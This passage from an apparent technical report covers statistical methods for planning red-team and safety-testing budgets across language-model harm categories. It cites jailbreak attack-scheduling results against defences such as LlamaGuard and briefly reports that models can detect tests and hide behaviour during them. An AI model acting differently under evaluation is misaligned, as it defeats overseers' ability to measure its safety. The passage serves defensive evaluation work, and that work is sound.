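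A positive control also has to respond to testing the way the real model does. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the real model hides its behaviour during tests and the control doesn't, the measured q₁ is too high, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Testing a long task in stages

Some dangerous tasks consist of several steps that an AI agent has to complete in order. Testing each step separately can show that complete success is very rare, with far fewer trials than testing the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a four-step task. The testers had started the agent ten times from a prepared position at the beginning of each step, and it never completed any of the steps.

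The highest success rate at which all 40 runs would fail at least 2.5% of the time is 8.8%. The chance of completing all four steps in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Reaching the same bound with complete attempts would take about 61,000 of them, all unsuccessful.

This saving depends on the strong assumption that at every step, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared position. If one hidden ability determines success at every step, an agent that passes the first will pass the rest, and multiplying the four chances gives a bound that is far too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

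The bound also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the team wants the chance of completing the task to stay below 1%, and counts each try at a step as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 clean runs support that limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten. The team should therefore find out how much progress the agent can save before deciding how many runs it needs.

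### When the budget can't clear a category

Suppose the limit for bioweapons help in the four-category example is 1 in 10,000. Even if the team spent its whole budget on that category and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000.

The team could ask for a larger budget, but it would need about three times its 10,000 trials. Even then, the model would have at least an 80% chance of passing only if its true failure rate were below about 1 in 130,000.

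The team could instead use a procedure that finds failures more efficiently. Importance sampling still estimates how often requests fail, provided its proposal distribution covers every kind of failure. Expert campaigns measure how often a determined attacker succeeds, so the team would need to set a limit on that rate. Showing that fewer than one campaign in ten succeeds would take 29 unsuccessful campaigns, or about 200 hours of expert work at seven hours each.

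The remaining choice is to rely on other evidence for bioweapons, where the trials can't show whether the failure rate is below the limit, and move them to a category where they probably can. Suppose cyberattack help has a limit of 1 in 500 and a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 trials, the team could allow up to 12 failures and still keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%. The category would then pass 79% of the time.

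With this budget and no reliable sharper procedure, the best choice is to move most of the trials out of bioweapons help. About 300 should stay, which is enough to catch a badly broken safeguard, since 300 trials without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Kaur recommends stating that a test can't certify such a category and naming the evidence the developer relies on instead. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

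### Dividing trials among several limits

Once the team has dropped the checks it can't complete, it has to divide the budget among the rest. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study how to sort options into those above and below a threshold with a fixed number of trials. Let Δ_h be the gap between a category's failure rate and its limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate falls on the wrong side of the limit is at most

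exp(−2 × n_h × Δ_h²).

To make this bound equal in every category, the team sets n_h proportional to 1 / Δ_h². Halving the gap Δ_h therefore quadruples the number of trials, and most trials go to the categories closest to their limits.

The team doesn't know the gaps, so Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm, APT, estimates them as it goes. After one trial in each category, it always picks the category with the smallest value of

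√n_h × |p̂_h − ℓ_h|,

where p̂_h is the measured failure rate and ℓ_h the limit.

Suppose the team has 2,000 trials to divide between harassment and fraud. Harassment has a true failure rate of 4% and a limit of 5%, while fraud has a true rate of 1% and a limit of 3%. The gaps are one and two percentage points, so harassment should get 1,600 trials and fraud 400. With an even split, the measured harassment rate would reach its limit by chance about 7% of the time, and the measured fraud rate almost never would. With the 1,600/400 split, the chance of an error in either category is about 3%.

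In simulations with ten options and success rates between 10% and 90%, only methods given the problem's difficulty in advance did better than APT. The theoretical guarantee is of little use at realistic budgets, since in the harassment and fraud example it would provide no assurance until about 1.4 million trials.

APT works badly when limits differ greatly. If the limit is 5% for harassment and 1 in 10,000 for bioweapons help, one trial without a failure in each category gives scores of 0.05 and 0.0001. Bioweapons help would need 250,000 trials without a failure to reach a score of 0.05, so APT would spend nearly the whole budget on that category and still not complete the check.

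Zhong, Huang and Liu (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, reduce this problem by taking account of how little rare outcomes vary. In their analysis, the difficulty of a category is

σ_h² / Δ_h² + 1 / Δ_h

instead of 1 / Δ_h². Suppose the bioweapons limit is 1 in 1,000, which 10,000 trials could check, and the true rate is still 1 in 10,000. Dividing the trials by 1 / Δ_h² would leave harassment with about 80, and its measured rate would reach the limit 40% of the time. Dividing them by the new formula gives harassment about 2,800 trials and bioweapons help 7,200, and the chance of an error in either category falls below 1%.

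Neither algorithm controls how often an unsafe category is declared safe. Both declare a category safe if its measured rate is below the limit, so a category without failures passes even after only ten trials. A safer approach is to use the gaps from a pilot to plan how to divide the budget, then fix the number of new trials and allowed failures for each category before the check begins.

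## Low past scores and high uncertainty as reasons to test a category

A team usually has results from the previous model before it starts testing a new one. It can put its trials in the categories where the previous model did badly, or in those where earlier testing left the failure rate most uncertain. Both rules are reasonable, but either can waste most of a budget.

### The case for following past failures

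Testers can find failures with little testing in a category with a low past score, as long as the weakness is still there. Software testing provides good evidence that failures persist. Haghighatkhah, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018), in *Test Prioritization in Continuous Integration Environments*, studied six open-source projects that rerun a set of automated tests after each round of changes. In four of the projects, fewer than 11% of the tests had ever failed. Yet failure history alone was enough to catch 57% to 97% of the faults that later changes introduced, depending on the project. In all six projects, ordering the tests by their latest result alone worked better than a random order.

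Failure history can't help with tests that have never failed, and its value depends on how much the system has changed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite a study of the Firefox browser in which failure history worked far better than other methods when releases came quickly, but not under the older, slower schedule. A new language model may differ from its predecessor much more than one software build differs from the next.

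### What happened in successive models

Two studies tested several related models in the same harm categories. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two automated attack methods on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an evolutionary search to attack four generations of Google's Gemma models in seven categories. Mitra reports the share of the search's best attacks that worked, so these rates are much higher than ordinary failure rates.

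The table shows what a team would have found by testing only the earlier model's worst category.

| Change of model | Worst category before | Its rate in the new model | Overall rate in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Child safety (10.8%) | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Child safety (5.2%) | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 | Cybercrime (70.4%) | 47.2% | 19.0% |
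| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Cybercrime (47.2%) | 83.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Cybercrime (83.3%) | 1.9% | 12.3% |

In three of the five cases, the category that had previously been worst produced failures at about twice the overall rate or more. In the other two, the team would have done better by spreading its trials over all the categories.

The rest of the ranking was less stable. Computed from Franco's counts, the rank correlation between category rates was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 0.36 for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With ten categories, chance could easily produce either figure. Criminal and economic harm ranked seventh of ten in Fable 5, at 1.7%, and first in Fable 5.1, at 13.5%. In the Gemma models, the misinformation rate rose from 16.7% in the second generation to 79.6% in the third, an increase that a team concentrating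 on cybercrime would have missed.

These comparisons are rough. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the overall increase, though it would not explain why child safety did not rise with most other categories. Mitra ran each search only three times, and Gemma 2's cybercrime rate varied from 11.1% to 80.6% between runs.

The categories where a model did badly in the past are a much better guide to its successor's weaknesses than the prompts that exposed them. When Mitra replayed the attacks from one Gemma generation on another, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. Cybercrime still remained the weakest category for three generations, so a team that returns to a weak category should expect to search for new prompts.

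Fixes also change the model, and failures can fall under one attack method while rising under another. Under the stronger of Franco's two attack methods, child-safety failures fell from 10.2% in Fable 5 to 5.5% in Fable 5.1. Under the weaker method they rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the combined rate barely changed. A team that retested with only the stronger method would have concluded that the fix had worked.

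A developer that hasn't fixed a known weakness may learn little from finding more failures there. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received evaluation findings every two weeks for five months but changed its production system only three times. The paper concludes that fixes were probably scarcer than information, although the company may have bundled many changes into each release.

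### Extreme scores drift back towards the average

The category with the worst score in a test often scored that badly partly by chance. Suppose ten categories all have a true failure rate of 2%, and a team runs 50 trials in each. The average category will have one failure, but the worst of the ten will have 2.7 on average, a failure rate of 5.4%. If the team tests that category again, it should expect a rate of 2%. A developer who tried a fix between the two tests might credit it for the improvement, even though the same drop would be expected without it.

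Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and road engineers deal with it when they look for accident black spots. *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* explains that a road with many accidents in one period tends to have fewer in the next through random variation alone. *Hotspot Identification for Shanghai Expressways Using the Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* describes this effect as a major weakness of ranking sites by raw accident counts.

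Rankings of language models have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that sorting noisy scores inflates those near the top and deflates those near the bottom. They checked this by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is largest in small tests.

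### Shrinking a past score

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each measured rate towards a typical rate and pulls hardest where there are few trials. The team describes what it expects before testing with a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). If it then sees C failures in N trials, the estimate is

(C + α) / (N + α + β).

Suppose experience with similar categories suggests a rate of about 1%, and the team gives that experience the weight of 100 trials, which is Beta(1, 99). After 3 failures in 50 trials, the estimate is

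(3 + 1) / (50 + 100) ≈ 2.7%,

not the raw 6%. This is a weighted average, one-third of the measured 6% plus two-thirds of the expected 1%. With 30 failures in 500 trials, the raw rate would still be 6% but the estimate would be 5.2%, because the evidence is stronger. With no failures in 50, it would be 0.7% instead of zero.

Shrinking the estimate from 6% to 2.7% also changes the allocation, because it reduces the category's standard deviation, and therefore its weight in Neyman's formula, by about a third. There is a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 0.7% and 5.8%. The raw figure of 6% is only just above that range, so it could still be correct.

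*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites results from pairs of identical clinical trials in which shrunken estimates for groups of patients could predict better than the raw estimates.

The prior strongly affects estimates from small tests. *DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing training questions in mathematics, centres the prior on the overall rate across topics and gives it a fixed weight. With a weight of 10 trials instead of 100, the estimate for 3 failures in 50 would be 5.2%, and with a weight of 1,000 it would be 1.2%. Sharing a prior also means treating the categories as broadly alike, so a heavily protected category needs its own. In the four-category example, 500 bioweapons trials would probably show no failures, and Beta(1, 99) would then give an estimate of 0.17%, 17 times the true rate.

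A team can also give old trials less weight because the model has changed. If the team counts each trial on the previous model as a fifth of a new one, 3 failures in 50 trials become 0.6 failures in 10, and the estimate falls to 1.5%.

### When a good score reflects an easy test

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applies a method from educational testing to six sets of safety questions. The method estimates each prompt's difficulty and each model's safety level from the pattern of responses. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores as close as 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 failures and 1 failure on 1,000 prompts.

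In this method, the information that a prompt gives about a model's safety is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe response. A prompt that the model handles safely 99% of the time gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating one that it handles safely half the time. A set of easy prompts can therefore give a high score without showing how the model would handle harder ones. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a single safety level may be too simple, because a model can be strong against one kind of harm and weak against another.

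The format of a test can also hide failures. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open-source models gave safe responses 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this did not reliably predict how they behaved later in a long conversation. The experiment used only two harmful requests, too few to establish how common the problem is.

A model can also score well because it often doesn't answer. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of Franco's attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Under the stronger attack method, Fable 5 failed less often overall (5.0% against 8.5%), but the two models' failure rates were nearly the same when they did reply (9.7% and 10.1%). If a developer makes the next version less evasive, a good score that came from not replying is a poor forecast of how that version will do.

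### How long past information helps

Information available before a test is most useful early on, when the team has few new results. In the airline experiment, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury showed that adding scenario features to Thompson sampling increased its total of impact-weighted failures by 5% with 50 trials and 3% with 100. With 150 or more trials, chance could explain the difference. Like past scores, scenario features indicate where to start.

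*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares past scores with live feedback more directly, but it is only indirect evidence because it schedules attack methods rather than harm categories. The researchers measured how often each of 30 attack methods succeeded on 50 harmful requests, then allowed up to five attempts on each request in a new set. With a fixed ranking, they tried the methods in order of past success. With Thompson sampling, they started from the same results and revised the order after each request. The table gives success rates on the first attempt and within five attempts.

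| Model and added defence | Fixed ranking | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 92% / 99% | 86% / 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B, none | 59% / 90% | 50% / 87% |
| GPT-5.2, none | 36% / 77% | 43% / 78% |
| GPT-5.2, Backtranslation | 12% / 62% | 25% / 62% |
| GPT-5.2, SmoothLLM | 27% / 51% | 26% / 55% |
| GPT-5.2, LlamaGuard | 3% / 19% | 5% / 25% |

Without a defence, the fixed ranking did as well as or better than Thompson sampling on two of the three models, where Thompson sampling lost some first attempts by trying methods with poor records. The old ranking became less reliable once the researchers added defences to GPT-5.2. With LlamaGuard, the previously top-ranked method fell out of the top ten. Feedback helped, but only the first-attempt gain with Backtranslation is large. Changing the order of the requests moved Thompson sampling's five-attempt results by 2 to 8 points, so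 the gains of 4 and 6 points with the other two defences may be partly luck.

When the researchers also removed the past results, the fixed ranking became a random order, and its first-attempt success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 36% to 5%. Thompson sampling's rate fell only from 43% to 40%, because it could relearn most of the ranking during the test.

It could relearn so quickly because the attacks succeeded often, but rare harms give almost no feedback. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that when an adaptive method tests a scenario only a few times because it has found no failures there, the team should treat the scenario as unexamined, not as safe.

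### Two kinds of uncertainty

The advice to test where uncertainty is highest is ambiguous, because "uncertainty" can mean two things. One is the spread of single outcomes, which machine learning researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If a trial succeeds with probability p, this spread has variance p(1 − p), which stays the same however many trials the team runs. The other is ignorance of p itself, called epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as results accumulate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) associates aleatoric uncertainty with dispersion in the data and epistemic uncertainty with a model's state of information.

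*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the error bar on a measured rate is epistemic, even though it comes from random outcomes. The error bar describes how well we know the rate, not how much individual events vary.

If a team's belief about a rate is Beta(a, b), with mean m = a / (a + b), its ignorance has variance

m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1).

The table starts from Beta(1, 99) in each row and gives both kinds of uncertainty as standard deviations.

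| Results so far | Estimated rate | Spread of one outcome | Ignorance of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 failures in 10,000 trials | 49.5% | 50 points | 0.5 points |
| 3 failures in 50 trials | 2.7% | 16 points | 1.3 points |
| No trials | 1.0% | 10 points | 1.0 points |

The team knows the rate very well for the category with 10,000 trials, even though its outcomes vary the most. Outcomes vary least in the untested category, but its rate is so uncertain that the standard deviation is as large as the estimate.

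The allocation methods respond to different kinds:

- Neyman allocation responds only to the spread of outcomes. If two categories have the same exposure and estimated rate, it treats them alike even if one estimate comes from ten trials and the other from 10,000.
- MC-UCB and TS-Neyman respond to the spread and also allow for ignorance of it.
- UCB1 and Thompson sampling, when used to search for failures, respond to ignorance of the rate, but only as a reason to hope for failures.
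- Epsilon-greedy responds to neither.
- The greedy method for repeating prompts responds to ignorance about one question, whether a prompt's pass rate is above the threshold.

### What a trial is worth

Neither kind of uncertainty is a sufficient reason to spend money, because a team can learn a great deal about a rate without anyone acting differently. Decision theorists measure a trial by the expected improvement in the decision it informs, which they call the value of information. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how to calculate it for public-health studies. If U(a, p) is the payoff of action a when the failure rate is p, the expected value of a set of trials is

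E[max over a of E(U(a, p) | results)] − max over a of E(U(a, p)).

The first term is the average payoff if the team sees the results and then picks the best action. The second is the average payoff of the best action chosen without seeing them. The difference can't be negative, and it is zero if the same action would be best whatever the results. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) gives a small example in which a signal is valuable only because one of its two possible readings would change the planner's choice.

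No number of trials can be worth more than knowing the rate exactly. The net benefit of the trials is their value minus their cost, and the best sample size is the one with the largest net benefit.

### A release decision with two categories

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and can still add a harassment filter, a fraud filter, or both. Each filter stops all failures in its category but also blocks legitimate requests. All the figures are invented.

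| | Harassment | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failure rates | 2% or 20%, equally likely | 0.5% (70% likely) or 1.5% (30% likely) |
| Harm per percentage point | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of the filter | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Failure rate above which the filter is worthwhile | 30% | 1% |
| Expected harm without the filter | $550,000 | $800,000 |

Without further testing, the developer should leave both filters off. The harassment rate is more uncertain than the fraud rate, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points compared with 0.46. In dollars, the uncertainty is about equal, at $450,000 for harassment and $458,000 for fraud. But harassment trials have no value because even the higher possible harassment rate is below the 30% at which that filter becomes worthwhile, so no result could change the decision.

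A single fraud trial has a 0.8% chance of failing. A failure would raise the chance of the higher rate from 30% to 56% and the expected harm to $1,062,500. The developer would then turn the filter on and save $62,500 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.008 × $62,500, or $500. The same calculation for larger tests gives the following values.

| Fraud trials | Failures needed to turn the filter on | Value of the test |
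|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $500 |
| 100 | 2 | $35,000 |
| 500 | 6 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $129,000 |
| Perfect knowledge | – | $150,000 |

If each trial costs $100, the net benefit is $25,000 for 100 trials, $50,000 for 500 and $29,000 for 1,000, so the developer should run around 500. It should spend nothing on harassment, although that category has a higher expected failure rate and a wider spread of outcomes, and the developer knows less about it. Even if weighted by the harm per percentage point, Neyman allocation would give harassment about a seventh of the trials.

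The answer changes if the developer has promised to publish an estimate of total harm. Jackson and colleagues treat estimation as a decision about which number to report, and they measure the value of information by how much it reduces variance. By that measure, harassment trials have value, and Neyman allocation applies.

A team that stops testing when the next trial is worth nothing can miss the value of running many trials. If the higher fraud rate had only a 10% chance of being true, one failure would not justify the filter, so a single trial would have no value and the team would never start. A hundred trials would still be worth about $3,000, because three failures would change the decision.

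### Harms the calculation leaves out

The harassment trials are worth nothing only because the developer is certain that the rate can't exceed 20%. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that people will find a new way to misuse the model and raise the rate to 60%. At that rate, unfiltered harassment would cost $3 million, twice the cost of the filter. Perfect knowledge of the rate would be worth 1% of the $1.5 million saved by using the filter, or $15,000. Running 20 trials for $2,000 would provide about $12,000 of that value if they included the new kind of misuse.

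More trials of the same kind may not remove all of a team's uncertainty about a category. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only a different source of data can remove. Another 10,000 single-turn prompts would give a team a better estimate of the single-turn failure rate, but would not reveal failures that appear only late in a conversation. To find those, the team has to test longer conversations. Finding other kinds of failure may require prompts in other languages or testers from a different background.

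There is a good argument for some open-ended exploration outside the listed categories, and software testing research offers modest support for it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that running the most dissimilar tests first beat a random order when there was no failure history, and that adding variety to an order based on past failures improved it, though in some projects only slightly.

Deciding how much exploration is enough is much harder. The calculation requires a probability and a severity for each possible harm, and nobody can estimate these for a harm that nobody has thought of. The team has to choose the share of the budget for exploration by judgement, and should set it aside before testing begins, because an allocation rule that counts only listed harms will otherwise assign those trials to the listed harms.

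## Severity weights and how developers set priorities

A team can measure a failure rate by running trials, but no number of trials will show how much worse one failure is than another. Someone has to decide whether a bioweapons failure counts as much as 10,000 harassment failures or only 100.

### Why severity needs its own number

A team needs separate estimates of likelihood and severity for each category, because it can't recover them from a single risk score that multiplies the two. Dividing the budget in proportion to such scores misallocates trials even if the scores are exactly right, because severity affects the Neyman allocation more strongly than the failure rate does. In the four-category example, cyberattack help and bioweapons help have almost the same expected harm but need very different numbers of trials.

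The two numbers also change for different reasons. In a draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its severity is zero, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

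Severity scores can distinguish models even when attacks on all of them nearly always succeed. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine models on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. After up to five rounds of conversation, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had each given harmful answers to 98.9% of the prompts, but Qwen3-8B had a severity-adjusted score of −0.341 and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had −0.304, where lower is worse.

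To calculate these scores, three AI judges label each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. They grade the severity of harmful disclosures as low, medium or high, which count as 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The answer's score is

0.5 × A − 0.5 × H × S × (1 − 0.2 × D),

minus a small penalty if the judges disagree. A is the share of judges who saw a safe alternative, H the share who saw a harmful disclosure, S the average severity those judges gave, and D the share who saw a legal or ethical disclaimer. Disclaimers and disagreements also affect the score, so severity may not explain the whole gap between the two models.

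Grading each answer also reveals differences that a single weight per category hides. If severity s varies among the failures in a category, the variance of one severity-weighted trial is

p × (average of s²) − (p × average of s)²,

where the averages are over failures. Suppose fraud failures still have an average severity of 10, but nine in ten have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91. The standard deviation of a fraud trial rises from 1.0 to 2.9, and fraud's allocation rises from 1,755 trials to 3,811. A category with a few very bad failures therefore needs more trials than its average severity suggests.

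### Scales, sums and estimated losses

A three-level scale is easy for judges to use, but with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, no failure can count more than three times as much as another. If the team in the example rated harassment low, fraud medium and the other two categories high, the allocation would be 6,318, 3,208, 459 and 16 trials. Bioweapons help would get 16 trials, compared with 7 if the team ignored severity. Dimino and colleagues designed their scale to compare financial harms, and a narrow range may be reasonable for that purpose.

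Weighted sums combine several scales. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe an automated red-teaming system that gives each failure a risk score of

0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence).

The first three scores run from 1 to 5, and the judge's confidence runs from 0 to 1. Failures that score at least 4.2 get top priority, and cutoffs at 3.2 and 2.0 separate the three lower bands.

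In any such sum, a high score on one scale can make up for a low score on another. A failure with the maximum severity and blast radius scores 3.7 if it is very hard to reproduce and the judge is only half sure of it, while a failure with middling severity and blast radius scores 3.8 if it has the top reproducibility score and the judge is certain. The total is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it may give a sensible order for reviewing failures. Every failure scores between 0.8 and 5, so the worst failure counts only about six times as much as the mildest.

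People use these scores to help decide which failures to review first, but the scores don't affect which category CART tests next. CART chooses that category by Thompson sampling, using plain failure counts. Its 12 default categories include refusing legitimate requests and supplying specialist knowledge that makes harmful acts more precise, and a failure in either adds one to that category's count. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI judges agreed well on whether a response was a failure but gave less consistent risk scores.

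Anthropic's draft framework allows a much wider range. It has five severity levels, from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak. Assessors score four things and add the results:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
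- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

Adding the scores is right if they are logarithms, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. But each point on any of the four scales would then have to multiply the harm by the same factor, which is a strong assumption for scales defined in words.

The framework also has a strict priority rule. If a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, scoring stops and the level is zero, however public or easy to use the jailbreak is. This makes sense because the other three scores don't matter without a gain in capability. A team could apply strict priority to harm categories too, by testing the most severe one until it meets its limit before starting on the next. In the example, where the bioweapons limit is 1 in 10,000, the team would need about three times its whole budget to meet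 that limit before testing any other category.

Estimates of losses avoid the problems of scales because a team can meaningfully add and multiply amounts of money or numbers of deaths, but the numbers are hard to find. A developer might estimate fraud losses from past cases, but for bioweapons it would have to guess how often a harmful answer leads to an attack. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion and a harassment failure does $1 of harm. If one bioweapons failure in ten million leads to an attack, each failure costs $10,000 on average. If one in a billion does, each costs $100. Relative to harassment, bioweapons would then have a severity weight of 10,000 under the first guess and 100 under the second, and a team may have little evidence for choosing between them.

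### What goes wrong when teams multiply ranks

As a shortcut, risk managers often score likelihood and severity on short scales and multiply the scores. The table ranks the four categories from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) on both, with likelihood defined as exposure times failure rate.

| Harm category | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Product | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.024 |
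| Fraud | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.030 |
| Cyberattack help | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.009 |
| Bioweapons help | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.010 |

Under this method, cyberattack help ties with fraud, although its expected harm is less than a third of fraud's. It also ranks above harassment, which has more than twice its expected harm.

The ranks only give an order, so any numbers in the same order would be equally valid. If the team labelled the severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, bioweapons help would move from joint last to first, although the harms had not changed.

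A better quick method is to make each point stand for a factor of ten and add the points. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the example's failures per million relevant uses (24,000, 3,000, 90 and 1) get 4, 3, 2 and 0 points. The severity weights get 0, 1, 2 and 4 points, so every category totals 4. The tie is fair because the expected harms differ by little more than a factor of three. This method doesn't create false differences, but it is too coarse to divide a budget.

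### How much depends on the bioweapons weight

The table shows how the severity-weighted Neyman allocation changes when the team lowers the bioweapons weight and leaves everything else the same.

| Bioweapons weight | Harassment | Fraud | Cyberattack help | Bioweapons help | Bioweapons share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 691 | 1,755 | 1,673 | 5,880 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 1,469 | 3,729 | 3,553 | 1,249 | 12% |
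| 100 | 1,655 | 4,201 | 4,004 | 141 | 1.4% |

*Trials from a budget of 10,000. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.*

At a weight of 100, a bioweapons failure counts as only as bad as a cyberattack failure, which few people would accept. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the weight should be 1,000 or 10,000, and bioweapons' share of the budget is almost five times as large at 10,000 as at 1,000.

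The next table shows how much planning with a wrong weight increases the variance of the estimated total harm. Each figure is that variance as a multiple of the smallest variance the team could have achieved with the right weight.

| Weight used for planning | Right weight is 10,000 | Right weight is 1,000 | Right weight is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
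| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.9 | 1 |

Setting a category's severity weight far too low does much more damage than setting it far too high, because under-testing does more harm than over-testing.

A team that can't agree on a weight can therefore plan for a range. If the right weight is anywhere between 100 and 10,000, using 3,000 keeps the variance within about 40% of the minimum. That weight gives an allocation of 1,175, 2,983, 2,843 and 2,998 trials. The best compromise is well above 1,000, the midpoint of that range on a log scale, because of the same asymmetry.

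### Equal quotas imply weights too

A team that gives every category the same number of trials may think it has avoided judging severity. But an even split minimises the variance of total expected harm only if w_h × s_h × σ_h is the same in every category, which means that

s_h must be proportional to 1 / (w_h × σ_h).

In the example, a fraud failure would have to be 3.9 times as bad as a harassment failure, a cyberattack failure 41 times as bad, and a bioweapons failure about 1,180 times as bad. These weights aren't absurd, but they come from exposure and failure rates, not from anyone's judgment of how bad the harms are. If bioweapons failures became rarer, their implied weight would rise.

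The way a team divides its list of harms also creates weights. Dimino and colleagues' test set has 34 sub-categories with nearly equal numbers of prompts (28 to 31 each). Because 13 of the sub-categories are kinds of fraud and only two concern discrimination, fraud has 379 of the 989 prompts (38%) and discrimination has 59 (6%). Fraud therefore counts more than six times as much as discrimination in the overall success rate. The small number of prompts per sub-category also makes each sub-category's estimate rough. With 29 prompts and a measured failure rate of 90%, the standard error is almost six percentage points.

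Collections of existing tests have the same problem. Of the 4,090 cases that Zhang and colleagues gathered for CART, 3,254 (80%) concern AI agents, mainly because two public test sets supplied 3,054 of them. Zhang and colleagues report the agent results separately, which keeps them from outweighing the other results.

### Whether to test the worst harms first

The best argument for severity-first testing is that developers can learn about common failures after release. Harassment failures are so frequent that user reports and monitoring would reveal many of them, and the developer could then fix the problem. If a model helps someone build a bioweapon, the first failure might do too much harm for a later fix to help. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say more generally that some AI harms could be irreversible or very large, which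 leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes.

One objection is that the weights are partly invented, and the first sensitivity table shows how much an invented number can matter. Another is that a team concentrating on catastrophic harms may overlook common lesser ones. For example, in Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of that decline came from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it from disordered eating and targeted violence. A team testing only cyberattacks and weapons would have missed it. The decline may overstate the danger, because Anthropic grades these tests strictly and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use.

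Severity weighting can leave enough trials to measure common failures, which strict priority leaves untested. Even with a bioweapons weight of 10,000, harassment gets 691 trials, enough to produce about 28 failures and estimate the 4% failure rate with a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Common failures need few trials, so a team can cover them with little of its budget.

A floor, or minimum quota, also limits the damage from a wrong weight. Suppose the team plans with a bioweapons weight of 100 but guarantees each category at least 500 trials. If 100 is right, the floor raises the variance by only 3%. If 10,000 is right, the floor cuts the variance from 25 times the lowest achievable to about 7 times.

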